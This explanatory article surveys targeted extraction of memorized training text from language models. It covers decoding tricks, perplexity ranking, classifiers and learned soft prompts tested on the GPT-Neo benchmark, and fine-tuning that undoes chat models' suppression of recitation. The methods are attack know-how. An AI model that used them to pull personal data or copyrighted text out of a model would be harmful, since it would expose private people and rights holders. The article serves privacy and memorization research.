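# Targeted extraction of training text from language models with optimized prompts

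## What targeted extraction is and what an attacker can optimize

Targeted extraction is an attack on a language model in which the attacker picks one piece of training text in advance and tries to make the model reproduce it. The piece might be the rest of a passage whose opening the attacker already has, or the phone number of a named person. Researchers use the attack to find out how much private or copyrighted text a model can leak. The simplest version uses a plain prompt, such as the opening of the passage. Other versions use an optimization algorithm to construct the prompt, which raises the questions of how much more text the optimized prompt extracts and whether that text came from the model or from the prompt itself.

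### Tokens, probabilities and memorized text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a sequence of tokens, it assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. *Privacy Considerations in Large Language Models* (Carlini, 2020) illustrates this with a nursery rhyme. After "Mary had a little", most of the probability goes to "lamb", but a training document that repeated "Mary had a little wombat" many times could make the model predict "wombat" instead. To generate text, a program picks the next token, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again.

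The probability of a whole continuation $s$ after a prompt $p$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

$$P(s \mid p) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} P(s_t \mid p, s_1, \dots, s_{t-1})$$

The product of the token probabilities shrinks quickly as the continuation gets longer. If the model gives each correct token a probability of 0.9, it produces a 50-token continuation about once in 194 attempts. At 0.99 per token, it does so about six times in ten. To reproduce a passage of this length word for word, the model must be nearly certain of almost every token, which is rare for ordinary prose unless the passage was in the training data.

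Training pushes towards such certainty because it adjusts the model's weights to raise the probability of each training text. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) point out in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* that a model that had memorized every continuation would get the best possible score. Real models memorize only part of their training data. In *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, Cooper (2026) distinguishes memorization, which is a fact about the weights, from extraction, which is a fact about the outputs and is often confused with memorization. A model can have memorized a text even if no known prompt makes the model output it.

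The reverse error is also easy to make, because a model can reproduce text it never memorized. A capable chatbot will repeat a sentence when asked. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) asked OLMo 2 32B Instruct, an open chat model, to repeat 3,000 passages from its training data and 3,000 from outside it, and it copied both sets at the same rate. Models can also produce short texts without having memorized them. With the base version of that model and Wikipedia passages, they found that 10-token continuations from outside the training data came out about 24% as often as continuations from inside it, purely because some short phrases are easy to predict. This is why the usual minimum is 50 tokens, which Cooper equates to roughly 37 words.

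### Targeted and untargeted attacks

Carlini and colleagues ran an untargeted attack. They drew 600,000 samples from OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2, ranked them by several measures of how likely each was to be training text, and inspected 1,800 high-ranked candidates. With OpenAI's help, they confirmed that 604 were memorized. Thirty-two of those contained contact details, 16 of them for private individuals. The attack collected whatever the model happened to produce, and the researchers chose not to target anyone.

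A targeted attack starts from a text that the attacker wants. Yu, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Bag of Tricks for Training Data Extraction from Language Models*, define it this way: given a prefix $p$ from the training data, generate the suffix to which the model assigns the highest probability,

$$s = \arg\max_{s'} P(s' \mid p)$$

The prefix is the known opening of a training passage, and the suffix is the continuation the attacker wants. Each is 50 tokens long in the GPT-Neo benchmark, a set of 15,000 training passages on which researchers have compared many of these attacks. The formula finds the most probable suffix, which is the true one only if the model has memorized the passage strongly enough to give the true continuation a higher probability than every plausible alternative. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses the standard term "discoverable"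 memorization for text that a model produces in response to its own prefix, and keeps "extractable" for text that someone can obtain without access to the training data.

### Generating candidates, then ranking them

Nobody can compute that maximum exactly. The open model GPT-Neo 1.3B has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, according to Hugging Face's *GPT-Neo* documentation, so there are $50{,}257^{50}$ possible 50-token suffixes. Attackers approximate the maximum in two stages. They generate candidate suffixes from the prefix, then score them and keep the best. *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine, 2025) describes this as the standard pipeline.

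The first stage depends on decoding, the rule that turns probabilities into a choice of token. Take an invented prefix, "The reading group meets at", with four possible next tokens:

| Next token | Model's probability | Temperature 0.5 | Top-k, k = 2 | Top-p, p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| noon | 0.50 | 0.685 | 0.625 | 0.526 |
| ten | 0.30 | 0.247 | 0.375 | 0.316 |
| nine | 0.15 | 0.062 | 0 | 0.158 |
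| dawn | 0.05 | 0.007 | 0 | 0 |

Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, here "noon". The rules in the last three columns reshape the probabilities and then draw a token at random. Temperature divides the model's raw scores by a constant before converting them to probabilities; a constant below 1 favors the leading tokens, and one above 1 flattens the differences. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens and rescales their probabilities. Top-p sampling, which Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) proposed in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, so it keeps fewer tokens when the model is more certain. If "noon" had a probability of 0.95, top-p at 0.9 would keep only "noon", while top-k at 2 would also keep a second token, which could lead the output away from a memorized passage.

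Beam search keeps a fixed number of partial continuations, extends each of them, and discards all but the most probable. Suppose the training text reads "ten sharp", and the model gives "noon" a probability of 0.5 and "ten" a probability of 0.3. Greedy decoding picks "noon". If the best token after it has a probability of 0.4, the whole continuation has a probability of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20. A beam of two also keeps "ten", and "sharp" follows it with a probability of 0.9, so "ten sharp" has a probability of 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27.

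In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) give an example from *The Great Gatsby*. Llama 1 13B, an open model from Meta, generates the exact suffix of one passage with a probability of 0.143, or about one time in seven. Greedy decoding produces a slightly different wording, so it misses the exact text every time. Twenty random samples would include the true suffix with a probability of about 95%, but the attacker would have up to 20 candidates without the true text to check them against.

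That is the job of the second stage. The usual score is perplexity, which measures how poorly the model predicted a text on average:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log P(s_t \mid p, s_1, \dots, s_{t-1})\right)$$

A perplexity of 2 corresponds to a choice between two equally likely tokens at each step. In the example, "ten sharp" scores 1.92 and the greedy continuation 2.24, so "ten sharp" ranks first. Attackers also rank their best guesses across prefixes to decide which ones to believe. For this reason, *Ethicist* (2023), a soft-prompt attack on GPT-Neo, makes a confidence score part of the task.

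Low perplexity is an imperfect sign of memorization because repetitive filler has it too. Carlini and colleagues found 9 memorized texts among the 100 they inspected when they sorted unprompted GPT-2 samples by perplexity alone. They found 59 when they compared perplexity with how much the zlib file compressor could shrink the same text. Repetitive text compresses well, so this comparison ranks it lower.

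### Decoding, words and vectors

An attacker who doesn't change the model's weights can adjust three things: the decoding, the words of the prompt, and the vectors the model receives in place of words.

Changing the decoding method takes little compute, and it helps when the model already gives the true suffix a fair probability after the prefix. When that probability is negligible, it helps little, and the attacker has to change what comes before the suffix.

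Small changes to a prompt can greatly affect how much memorized text a model reproduces. When Carlini and colleagues prompted GPT-2 with "3.14159", they got 25 correct digits of π with greedy decoding and 500 with a search similar to beam search. With the prompt "pi is 3.14159", greedy decoding alone produced 799. The prompt also mattered for the web text they extracted. They had found 273 samples using short snippets from the internet, and none came back reliably from the same snippet, but nearly all did when the prompt included everything that preceded the memorized part. They concluded that better prompts would probably uncover much more memorized text, and prompt-optimization attacks search for such prompts.

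A hard prompt is made of real tokens, so anyone can type it into any interface. Finding a good one is difficult because tokens are discrete, so a search algorithm has to swap whole tokens and test the result instead of making small adjustments. With GPT-Neo's vocabulary, there are about $10^{94}$ possible 20-token prompts.

Vectors avoid this difficulty. GPT-Neo 1.3B first uses a lookup table to replace each token with a vector of 2,048 numbers, and all later computation operates on vectors. Hugging Face's code for the model also lets a user skip the lookup and supply vectors directly. A sequence of trainable vectors supplied this way is called a soft prompt. Its vectors need not match any entry in the table, so they need not correspond to any words, and an algorithm can adjust them in arbitrarily small steps.

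An attacker can optimize a soft prompt by prompt tuning, which Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021) presented in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* as a way to adapt a model to ordinary language tasks. The attacker starts with random vectors $v$, or copies of real tokens' vectors, and places them in front of a known prefix $p$. The model computes the probability of the true suffix $s$. An algorithm then calculates how a slight change to each number in the soft prompt would affect that probability, and shifts every number a little in the direction that raises it. This is gradient descent on the loss $-\log P(s \mid v, p)$. The attacker repeats it many times, usually over many passages, while the model's weights stay frozen.

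A soft prompt of 100 vectors for GPT-Neo 1.3B has 100 × 2,048 = 204,800 trainable numbers, about one for every 6,300 weights in the model. An addition this small can still change a model's behavior a lot. Lester and colleagues found that prompt tuning an 11-billion-weight model performed as well on a set of English comprehension tasks as retraining all of its weights.

*Prefix-Tuning* (Li and Liang, 2021) adds "virtual tokens" that supply trainable vectors at every layer of the network, whereas prompt tuning supplies them only at the input. The "prefix" is this set of learned vectors, not the opening of a training passage. At each layer, a virtual token supplies two vectors, a key and a value, which the model uses when processing later positions. GPT-Neo 1.3B has 24 layers and each vector has 2,048 numbers, so one virtual token requires 24 × 2 × 2,048 = 98,304 numbers. A hundred require about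 9.8 million, 48 times as many as the soft prompt. Li and Liang found that updating these vectors directly made training unstable, so during training they produced them by passing a smaller table of trainable numbers through a large auxiliary network. Afterwards they needed to keep only the vectors.

The soft prompt is large enough to contain the target text, so the model may be copying the text from the prompt instead of recalling it from training. Encoding any 50-token suffix from GPT-Neo's vocabulary takes fewer than 800 bits, while the soft prompt's 204,800 numbers, at 16 bits each, take up more than three million. Inspecting the vectors is unlikely to reveal the text, because Lester and colleagues could recognize little in their learned prompts except the answer labels they had sometimes used as starting values. The better safeguard is to train one shared prompt on some texts and test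 it on others. A per-target prompt can't be tested this way because it is fitted to a single known text.

### What the attacker needs

The attacks differ in what the attacker must have before starting.

| What the attacker changes | Access to the model | Known about the target | Other training passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding and ranking | Output probabilities | Prefix | None, or some for choosing settings |
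| Words of the prompt, by hand | Replies | Prefix, or only a name | None |
| Vectors, one shared prompt | Weights | Prefix, or only a name | Many |
| A per-target prompt | Usually weights | The entire text | None |

Soft prompts need white-box access, meaning the model's weights and the gradients computed from them. *CoSPED* (2025), another soft-prompt attack, acknowledges this and presents the white-box attacker as a worst case for studying leaks and defenses. The term black-box covers two different situations. Al Sahili and colleagues call their attacker black-box but let it see the probability of each token, which it needs to compute perplexity. Users of commercial chatbots often get less. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, worked through interfaces that returned replies without probabilities.

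Assuming that the attacker knows the prefix is also a strong assumption. It is realistic for a publisher checking for its own articles, or a researcher with a copy of the training data. An attacker looking for a stranger's phone number may have only the person's name, and must guess the words that came before the number in the original document.

Shared soft prompts require even more knowledge, because the optimizer needs examples to learn from. *Ethicist* assumes that the attacker has a set of true prefix-suffix pairs from the training data, arguing that large training sets generally include public material such as Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. This assumption clearly holds for GPT-Neo, whose training data anyone could download. It is weaker when the developer keeps the training data secret, because the attacker then has to guess which public pages the model was trained on.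 *Retracing the Past* (2025) identifies this reliance on known training data as a limitation of several extraction methods and tries to recover memorized text without it.

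## Attacks that change only the decoding and ranking

The simplest attacks on the GPT-Neo benchmark use the prefix as given and change only the decoding and ranking. Optimizing a prompt is worth the effort only if the result beats these attacks.

The benchmark comes from a contest that Google Research held in 2022 and 2023, with GPT-Neo 1.3B as the target. Each entrant listed guessed suffixes in order of confidence. The score, recall at 100 errors, is the share of suffixes that the entrant guessed exactly right before the 100th wrong guess in the list. Google Research promised an official leaderboard on the contest's page, *Training Data Extraction Challenge* (2022), but the page listed no winner or final scores as of May 2024, so it is unclear who won.

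### Getting the true suffix among the candidates

*Targeted Attack on GPT-Neo for the SATML Language Model Data Extraction Challenge* (Al-Kaswan, Izadi and van Deursen, 2023), an entry from Delft University of Technology, compared decoding methods on 100 prefixes. It measured candidate coverage, the share of prefixes for which the true suffix appears anywhere among the guesses.

| Decoding method | Candidates per prefix | Candidate coverage |
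|---|---|---|
| "Greedy", k = 10 | 10 | 50% |
| Contrastive search | 1 | 28% |
| Contrastive search | 10 | 58% |
| Contrastive search | 100 | 69% |
| Beam search, 10 beams | 10 | 67% |
| Beam search, 25 beams | 25 | 53% |
| Beam search, 50 beams | 3 | 57% |

Contrastive search is a decoding method meant to stop models from repeating themselves. It chooses each token in four steps:

1. The model computes the probability of every possible next token, and the program keeps the k most probable.
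2. The program appends each of these tokens to the text in turn and runs the model again to get the token's hidden vector, the list of numbers that represents it in that context.
3. The program compares this vector with those of all earlier tokens and notes the highest cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction.
4. The program picks the token with the highest score, which rewards probability and penalizes similarity:

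$$\text{score}(v) = (1-\alpha)\,P(v \mid x_{<t}) \;-\; \alpha \max_{j<t} \cos(h_v, h_{x_j})$$

Here $x_{<t}$ is the text so far, $h$ is a hidden vector, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. With $\alpha = 0$ the method is the same as greedy decoding. The contrastive runs in the table used $\alpha = 0.6$ and k = 4. Suppose the next token of a memorized passage has a probability of 0.90 and a similarity of 0.95 to an earlier token, while another candidate has a probability of 0.05 and a similarity of 0.30. The memorized token scores 0.4 × 0.90 − 0.6 × 0.95 = −0.21. The other candidate scores 0.4 × 0.05 − 0.6 × 0.30 = −0.16, so the method chooses it. This is odd for an extraction attack, because the attacker wants the training text with all its repetitions.

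Contrastive search as defined above involves no random draw, so 100 runs on one prefix should return the same suffix 100 times. But coverage in the table rose from 28% to 69%, so some randomness must have entered, and Al-Kaswan and colleagues do not explain how. The "greedy" row has the same problem, since k = 10 is a setting for top-k sampling and true greedy decoding can't produce ten different suffixes. If the program drew tokens at random from the top four, the advantage over the k = 10 run may come from the narrower choice and have little to do with the similarity penalty. The sample is also small. With 100 prefixes, a rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 10 points either way, and the other contrastive settings, which scored between 46% and 52%, all fall within that margin of the "greedy" run.

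The benefit of drawing more candidates is on firmer ground. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, give the arithmetic. If the model produces the true suffix with probability $p_z$ in one attempt, the chance that it appears at least once in $n$ independent attempts is

$$1 - (1 - p_z)^n$$

A 95% chance of success requires a $p_z$ of about 26% with 10 attempts, but only about 3% with 100. Extra attempts can therefore extract passages that the model has memorized too weakly to produce most of the time.

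A hundred guesses are still far too few to hit an ordinary 50-token suffix by luck. Hayes and colleagues tested this on Pythia 2.8B, another open model trained on the same data as GPT-Neo, using 10,000 emails that were not in that data. Even with 50,000 attempts, almost none of the emails had at least a 10% chance of being generated.

Beam search with 10 beams covered almost as many prefixes as 100 contrastive candidates, with a tenth of the guesses. Al-Kaswan and colleagues still rejected it because beams wide enough to compete were too slow and used too much memory. Later work is more favorable to beams of moderate width. Cooper and colleagues note that a memorized suffix stays near the top of the model's ranking at almost every step, so it tends to survive each round of pruning. They tested a version of beam search on a *Great Gatsby* passage with Llama 2 7B, counting any suffix within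 five token edits of the original. With about as much computation as 20 random samples, which produced no such suffixes, the search found suffixes that accounted for 89% of the probability they had estimated from 10,000 samples.

### Choosing one candidate and ranking the choices

Al-Kaswan and colleagues generated 100 candidate suffixes for each of 1,000 test prefixes, and the true suffix was among them for 66.9% of prefixes. They then kept only the candidate with the lowest loss for each prefix, which is also the one with the lowest perplexity when the suffixes are of equal length. That candidate was the true suffix for 49.8% of prefixes. For another 171 prefixes, the true suffix had been generated but was discarded at this step.

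Better decoding can't rescue those 171, because the model considered another suffix more probable than the true one.

The passages suggest why this happens so often. Yu and colleagues print six examples from the contest's data, and all six are legal notices, mostly software licenses. Each 100-token passage occurs only once in the training data, but the same license appears in many files with small differences in wording and layout. The model has probably learned several versions, and the one the attacker wants may not be the most common. In one of the printed failures, the generated suffix differs from the true one only in the position of a line break.

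The contest counted that as a wrong answer. A looser standard would change the totals. When Cooper and colleagues accepted small differences, the share of Wikipedia passages they could extract from the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model rose from 1.42% to 2.57%.

Contest entrants also had to rank their chosen suffixes by confidence, and loss alone is a flawed measure of confidence. *Ethicist* argues that a suffix made of common words can get a much higher likelihood than one made of rare words, even if both are correct. Al-Kaswan and colleagues therefore trained a classifier on 14,000 prefixes with known answers to predict whether the chosen suffix was right. Its inputs were the loss, the text of the prefix and suffix, and the number of distinct candidates the model had produced. Loss was by far the most useful input, the text helped somewhat, and the number of candidates hardly mattered.

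The best classifier came from AutoSklearn, a tool that tries many standard machine-learning methods and combines the best ones. With it, the attack scored 0.405, 34% higher than the 0.301 of the baseline attack that Al-Kaswan and colleagues used for comparison. On the contest's validation prefixes it scored 0.413. A plain logistic regression on word frequencies, which took three seconds to train, reached 0.397, so the more elaborate classifier added little. Several other standard methods did much worse, and one scored 0.097.

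The attack needed about an hour on a consumer graphics card to generate candidates for 1,000 prefixes, roughly as long as the baseline. The comparison changed both the candidates and the ranking, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the classifier.

### A dozen changes, tested mostly one at a time

Yu and colleagues used the same model and the contest's data, and tested on 1,000 prefixes. Their default attack samples each token from the 10 most probable and ranks the resulting suffixes by perplexity. What they call "precision" is the exact-match rate, the share of prefixes for which the attack reproduces every token of the suffix.

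They also report the contest's score, but on a different scale. If $e$ is the number of correct guesses before the 100th error, their "recall" is

$$r = \frac{e}{e + 100}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad e = \frac{100\,r}{1 - r}$$

This $r$ is the share of guesses that are correct at the moment of the 100th error. Their best figure for GPT-Neo 1.3B, 77.6%, converts to about 346 correct suffixes in 1,000, fewer than the 405 that correspond to Al-Kaswan and colleagues' 0.405. The scale also compresses differences near the top, so a rise from 65.6% to 77.6% means 155 more correct suffixes.

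The table gives the converted scores. Yu and colleagues used two different baselines, so each change appears below the one they compared it with.

| Attack | Exact-match rate | Correct before the 100th error |
|---|---|---|
| **Higher baseline** | 37.0% | 326 |
| Temperature 0.3 | 48.9% | 324 |
| Beam search, 2 beams | 50.6% | 320 |
| Beam search, 5 beams | 51.3% | 322 |
| Automatically tuned sampling | 49.4% | 327 |
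| Reward for confident tokens | 40.6% | 341 |
| **Lower baseline** | 19.5% | 191 |
| Several context lengths, averaged | 47.4% | 346 |
| Look-ahead over 30 tokens | 36.7% | 270 |
| Position shifting | 16.4% | 64 |

Lowering the temperature helps because a small chance of error at each token compounds over a 50-token suffix. If the model gives every correct token a probability of 97%, sampling at temperature 1 produces the whole suffix only 22% of the time. At temperature 0.3, each of those probabilities rises above 99.99%, even if a single other token had the remaining 3%, and the model produces the whole suffix more than 99.9% of the time.

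Top-p sampling has a similar effect. The best setting was about 0.6, which raised the exact-match rate by 31%, to roughly 48.5%. At that setting, if a token has a probability of at least 60%, it is the only candidate kept, so decoding is greedy at those steps and samples only at the others. Yu and colleagues note that good settings for writing stories can be quite different from good settings for extraction.

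An optimizer that tuned five sampling settings together for up to 1,000 rounds reached an exact-match rate of 49.4%, compared with 48.8% for settings chosen by hand. A mild penalty on repeated tokens made almost no difference, and a strong one lowered the rate. Rewarding repetition cut it to 19.8%.

With beam search, increasing the number of beams from one to two produced nearly all of the improvement. Seven beams scored 51.1%, no better than five, and needed 21.5 gigabytes of memory, compared with 12 for two beams.

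**Several context lengths.** Training software packs documents into sequences of fixed length, so a passage may have been cut off at a different point in training than in the attacker's prefix. Yu and colleagues had the model predict each token four times, once from all the preceding text and then with the first one, two and three tokens removed. They averaged the four sets of probabilities, giving shorter contexts less weight. Another version counted votes for the five most probable tokens at each context length and reached 46.7%. They suggest that the method works by preventing early mistakes, since one wrong token often makes all the later ones wrong.

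**Look-ahead.** This method judges a token partly by what can follow it. For one step ahead, Yu and colleagues use Bayes' rule:

$$P(x_n \mid x_{n+1}, x_{<n}) = \frac{P(x_{n+1} \mid x_n, x_{<n})\,P(x_n \mid x_{<n})}{\sum_{x'} P(x_{n+1} \mid x', x_{<n})\,P(x' \mid x_{<n})}$$

The numerator is the same product that ranked "ten sharp" above the greedy choice "noon" in the earlier beam search example. A full sum would cover more than 50,000 tokens, so they included only the most probable ones. The exact-match rate was 33.1% with 10 tokens, 35.5% with 20 and 36.7% with 30, and the amount of computation grew in proportion to the number of tokens.

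**Position shifting.** GPT-Neo adds a vector to each token to mark its position in the input. A passage from the middle of a training sequence therefore gets different position vectors when it is placed at the start of a prompt. Yu and colleagues tried to recover the original position by shifting the prefix and keeping the shift that gave it the lowest perplexity. The average number of wrong tokens per suffix fell from 26.9 to 21.2, but the attack did worse under the exact-match test, which gives no credit for partly correct suffixes. Fewer suffixes were entirely correct, and the number correct before the 100th error fell from 191 to 64.

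The most effective change to the ranking subtracted 0.1 from a candidate's perplexity for every token whose probability was above 0.9 and clearly higher than any alternative's. Forty such tokens lower the score by 4. Perplexity can't go below 1 and is usually close to 1 for memorized text, so the deduction outweighs the original perplexity and the ranking becomes largely a count of confident tokens. This helps with memorized passages that contain one or two surprising words, which raise perplexity sharply.

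Dividing perplexity by the compressed size of the text left the exact-match rate almost unchanged at 37.1%. The same kind of comparison had worked well in the untargeted attack on GPT-2, but here all the candidates for a prefix continue the same text, so they probably compress about equally well.

The gains from these changes were not additive. Using several context lengths gave 46.8% with the confidence reward, 46.7% with two beams, and 46.5% with tuned sampling, while two beams with tuned sampling gave 46.4%. All four combinations did worse than either several context lengths or two beams alone. Switching to a larger model helped more. On GPT-Neo 2.7B, several context lengths with the confidence reward reached 54.8% and produced about 441 correct suffixes before the 100th error.

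### How much of the gain comes from a weak default

Yu and colleagues do not explain why one baseline is 19.5% and the other 37.0%. The number of candidates may be the reason, since an attacker who draws a single random suffix has nothing to rank. Al-Kaswan and colleagues saw coverage double when they went from one candidate to ten. The choice of baseline has a large effect on the headline results. Averaging over several context lengths raised the exact-match rate to 47.4%, which is a 143% improvement over the lower baseline and a 28% improvement over the higher one.

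Both baselines are weak because they draw tokens at random from the top 10, which is a poor way to guess a memorized text in a single attempt. Hayes and colleagues compared greedy decoding with random sampling on Enron emails in Pythia 2.8B's training data. Greedy decoding extracted 1.3% of the emails in one attempt. Random sampling from the top 40 tokens needed more than 17 attempts per email to give a similar share an even chance of being extracted.

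Greedy decoding is therefore a fairer baseline. Wizwand's *Training Data Extraction on The Pile (train)*, a listing of published benchmark results, includes an exact-match rate of 45% for GPT-Neo 1.3B from May 2023, apparently for greedy decoding with no added prompt. Measured against that figure, most of the gains shrink:

| Attack | Gain over its own baseline | Gain over 45% |
|---|---|---|
| Several context lengths | 27.9 points | 2.4 points |
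| Temperature 0.3 | 11.9 points | 3.9 points |
| Beam search, 2 beams | 13.6 points | 5.6 points |
| Beam search, 5 beams | 14.3 points | 6.3 points |

By this estimate, about nine tenths of the gain from using several context lengths could come from no longer choosing tokens at random. For five beams, the share is a little over half. The comparison is rough because the 45% may come from different test prefixes, and a rate near 50% measured on 1,000 prefixes has a margin of error of about 3 points. Beam search probably improves on greedy decoding, since it can recover suffixes that contain a second-choice token. The evidence that the other methods improve on it is weaker.

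This would also explain why the gains from the tricks did not add together. Low temperature, narrow top-p sampling and beam search all push the output towards the model's most probable suffix. Once an attack finds that suffix, searching harder doesn't help. The best results of Yu and colleagues lie between 47% and 51%, and Al-Kaswan and colleagues got 49.8% by keeping the lowest-loss candidate out of 100. These procedures are very different but give similar figures, which suggests that the true suffix is the most probable one for only about half of these prefixes.

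Random sampling has an advantage when the attacker can check guesses, as when someone trying card numbers can discard the wrong ones. Hayes and colleagues calculated that, with enough attempts, sampling could extract 9.04% of the Enron emails from Pythia 2.8B, nearly seven times as many as greedy decoding. The decoding method can also change which model looks safer. Greedy decoding extracted more emails from Pythia 1B than from GPT-Neo 1.3B, while repeated sampling extracted more from GPT-Neo at every number of attempts.

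The contest allowed no such checking, and better decoding barely changed its score. With two beams, Yu and colleagues got 136 more correct suffixes than the higher baseline, but the contest's score, the number correct before the 100th error, went from 326 to 320. The additional suffixes evidently ranked too low to count. Yu and colleagues conclude that generating suffixes matters more than ranking them, which holds for the exact-match rate but not for the contest's score. There, the confidence reward gained 15 suffixes, while the changes to temperature and beams gained none.

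Al-Kaswan and colleagues' result also suggests that ranking affects the score. After choosing one suffix per prefix, they had 498 correct, fewer than the 513 that Yu and colleagues got with five beams, but they scored 405 while the five-beam attack scored 322. The most likely reason is their classifier, which had the advantage of training on 14,000 solved examples.

The real gap may be larger, because Al-Kaswan and colleagues appear to have used a stricter cutoff than the contest did. They describe their score as recall at a 10% false positive rate and stop counting at "10% errors", which for 1,000 prefixes seems to mean 100 errors. On the validation prefixes, their classifier accepted 532 suffixes, of which 445 were right and 87 wrong. Accepted suffixes come first in the ranking, so the attack must have found at least 445 correct suffixes before its 100th error, but the reported score is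 413. If the cutoff was stricter, 405 is an underestimate too.

Al-Kaswan and colleagues' attack failed to produce the true suffix for about a third of the prefixes, even with 100 candidates for each. They had not altered the prefixes, and they suggested prompt engineering or prefix-tuning to recover more of the missing suffixes.

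## Learned soft prompts: one for all prefixes, or one computed from each

In *Controlling the Extraction of Memorized Data from Large Language Models via Prompt-Tuning*, Ozdayi, Peris and colleagues (2023), working at Amazon, trained one soft prompt on thousands of passages and tested it by placing it before prefixes not used to train it. In *Unlocking Memorization in Large Language Models with Dynamic Soft Prompting*, Wang, Bao and colleagues (2024) replaced the single prompt with a network that computes a different one from each prefix.

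### Training one prompt for every prefix

Ozdayi and colleagues randomly split the 15,000 passages of the GPT-Neo benchmark into 14,000 for training and 1,000 for testing. They then applied prompt tuning with the model frozen. They initialized the soft prompt with the vectors of randomly chosen words and used gradient descent to make the true suffixes more probable, going through the training passages 15 times. They placed the finished prompt before each test prefix and had the model generate 50 tokens with greedy decoding.

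The loss counted only the suffix tokens. Ozdayi and colleagues also tried a loss over the whole passage, including the prefix, but it gave a smaller improvement. That loss also trains the prompt to predict the prefix, which the attacker already has.

Training one prompt took about 54 minutes on eight GPUs. Ozdayi and colleagues repeated each experiment five times with new random splits, and got these exact-match rates:

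| Model | No prompt, greedy | 100-vector prompt, greedy | Best result with a prompt and beam search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo 125M | 16.9% | 25.8% | 28.3% |
| GPT-Neo 1.3B | 45.0% | 54.3% | 61.4% |

With greedy decoding, the prompt added 8.9 percentage points on the smaller model and 9.3 on the larger. It also helped with better decoding. Yu and colleagues reached at most 51.3% on GPT-Neo 1.3B with beam search alone, about 10 points below the best result here, although the test prefixes differed. The prompt therefore does more than help the attacker find the suffix to which the model already assigned the highest probability.

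Longer prompts raised the extraction rate up to about 100 vectors, after which it levelled off. Ozdayi and colleagues ruled out overfitting as the reason because the loss on unseen passages did not rise during training.

Much of the benefit seems to come at the start of the suffix. When only five correct tokens were required, the prompt added 5.3 points on the larger model, more than half of its gain at 50 tokens. *CoSPED* repeated the attack with 100 vectors and found the first 10 tokens correct for 74.3% of prefixes, the first 30 for 59.7% and all 50 for 53.6%. About nine in ten of the suffixes that were correct after 30 tokens therefore stayed correct to the end.

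The length of the prefix matters far more than the length of the prompt. These are *CoSPED*'s exact-match rates for the attack on GPT-Neo 1.3B:

| Soft prompt | 50-token prefix | 100-token prefix | 150-token prefix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 vectors | 50.0% | 75.8% | 91.9% |
| 100 vectors | 53.6% | 76.2% | 92.5% |
| 150 vectors | 54.7% | 79.5% | 91.0% |

Giving the model 50 more tokens of the real passage adds more than 20 points, while adding 80 more learned vectors adds at most 3.6. Ozdayi and colleagues found that the learned prompt's advantage over the prefix alone shrinks as the prefix gets longer, so the prompt is most useful to an attacker who knows little of the passage.

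The last column also suggests that GPT-Neo has memorized nearly all of these passages. When it fails to reproduce one from a 50-token prefix, the text is usually in the weights but the prefix is too weak to elicit it, so a better prompt could extract much more of the memorized text.

### Why one prompt can help with texts it never saw

Li and Liang had already found that learned prefixes work well in domains they weren't trained on, and called the reason an open question.

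The mechanics are simple enough. GPT-Neo processes text from left to right, so what it computes at the soft prompt's positions can't depend on the passage that follows. At every layer, those positions offer later tokens the same information, whatever the passage. The only thing that varies is how much each token draws on it. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) describes this for prefix-tuning as a weighted mixture, and the same formula holds for a soft prompt within any one attention layer:

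$$o_i' = \Big(1 - \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\Big)\,o_i + \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,v_j$$

Here $o_i$ is the attention output token $i$ would have from the rest of the text alone, $v_j$ is the value vector for the $j$-th added vector, and $\alpha_{ij}$ is the attention weight from token $i$ to that vector. These weights tend to be small when the text is long compared with the prompt, which may be another reason the gain shrinks with longer prefixes.

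A shared prompt therefore uses the same small set of vectors to influence the model's output on every passage. Under greedy decoding, this helps only if it makes the true token the model's top choice where it wasn't already. Adding arbitrary text before the prefix can lower extraction rates. When Wang and colleagues put the first 50 tokens of the vocabulary there, the exact-match rate on GPT-Neo 1.3B fell from 46.0% to 39.2%.

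The prompt may transfer because it makes the model more likely to continue memorized text verbatim in general. At many points the model could produce either the memorized wording or a plausible new one, and a prompt that makes the memorized wording more probable would help with any memorized text.

Fine-tuning experiments show that something like this can happen. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into the original passages of Haruki Murakami's novels. Given summaries of other books, the models then reproduced long stretches of work by more than 30 unrelated authors. Training on Virginia Woolf's novels worked about as well on *The Handmaid's Tale*, the only book tested. Training on machine-written stories in the same format barely worked. This suggests that the models learned to recite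 memorized text, and that the summary format alone could not teach them to do so.

In *Verifiable by Design*, Zhang, Marone and colleagues (2024) found a milder version of this when they trained Llama 2 7B Chat to prefer answers that quote Wikipedia. The share of 25-character strings in its answers that also appear in Wikipedia rose from 34.9% to 54.5%. On questions from a source not used in the training, it rose from 26.8% to 41.4%.

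Both experiments changed the models' weights, which a soft prompt does not do. Both also used chat models, and chat training can suppress recitation. Liu and colleagues measured this on Llama 3.1 405B as the share of each book's words that the model reproduced in matching runs of at least five words. The model reproduced up to 92.0% of a book before chat training, between 10.5% and 24.5% after it, and between 49.7% and 80.3% once the chat version was fine-tuned. Much of the fine-tuning's effect was therefore to undo the chat training. GPT-Neo had no chat training, so a soft prompt has no such suppression to remove.

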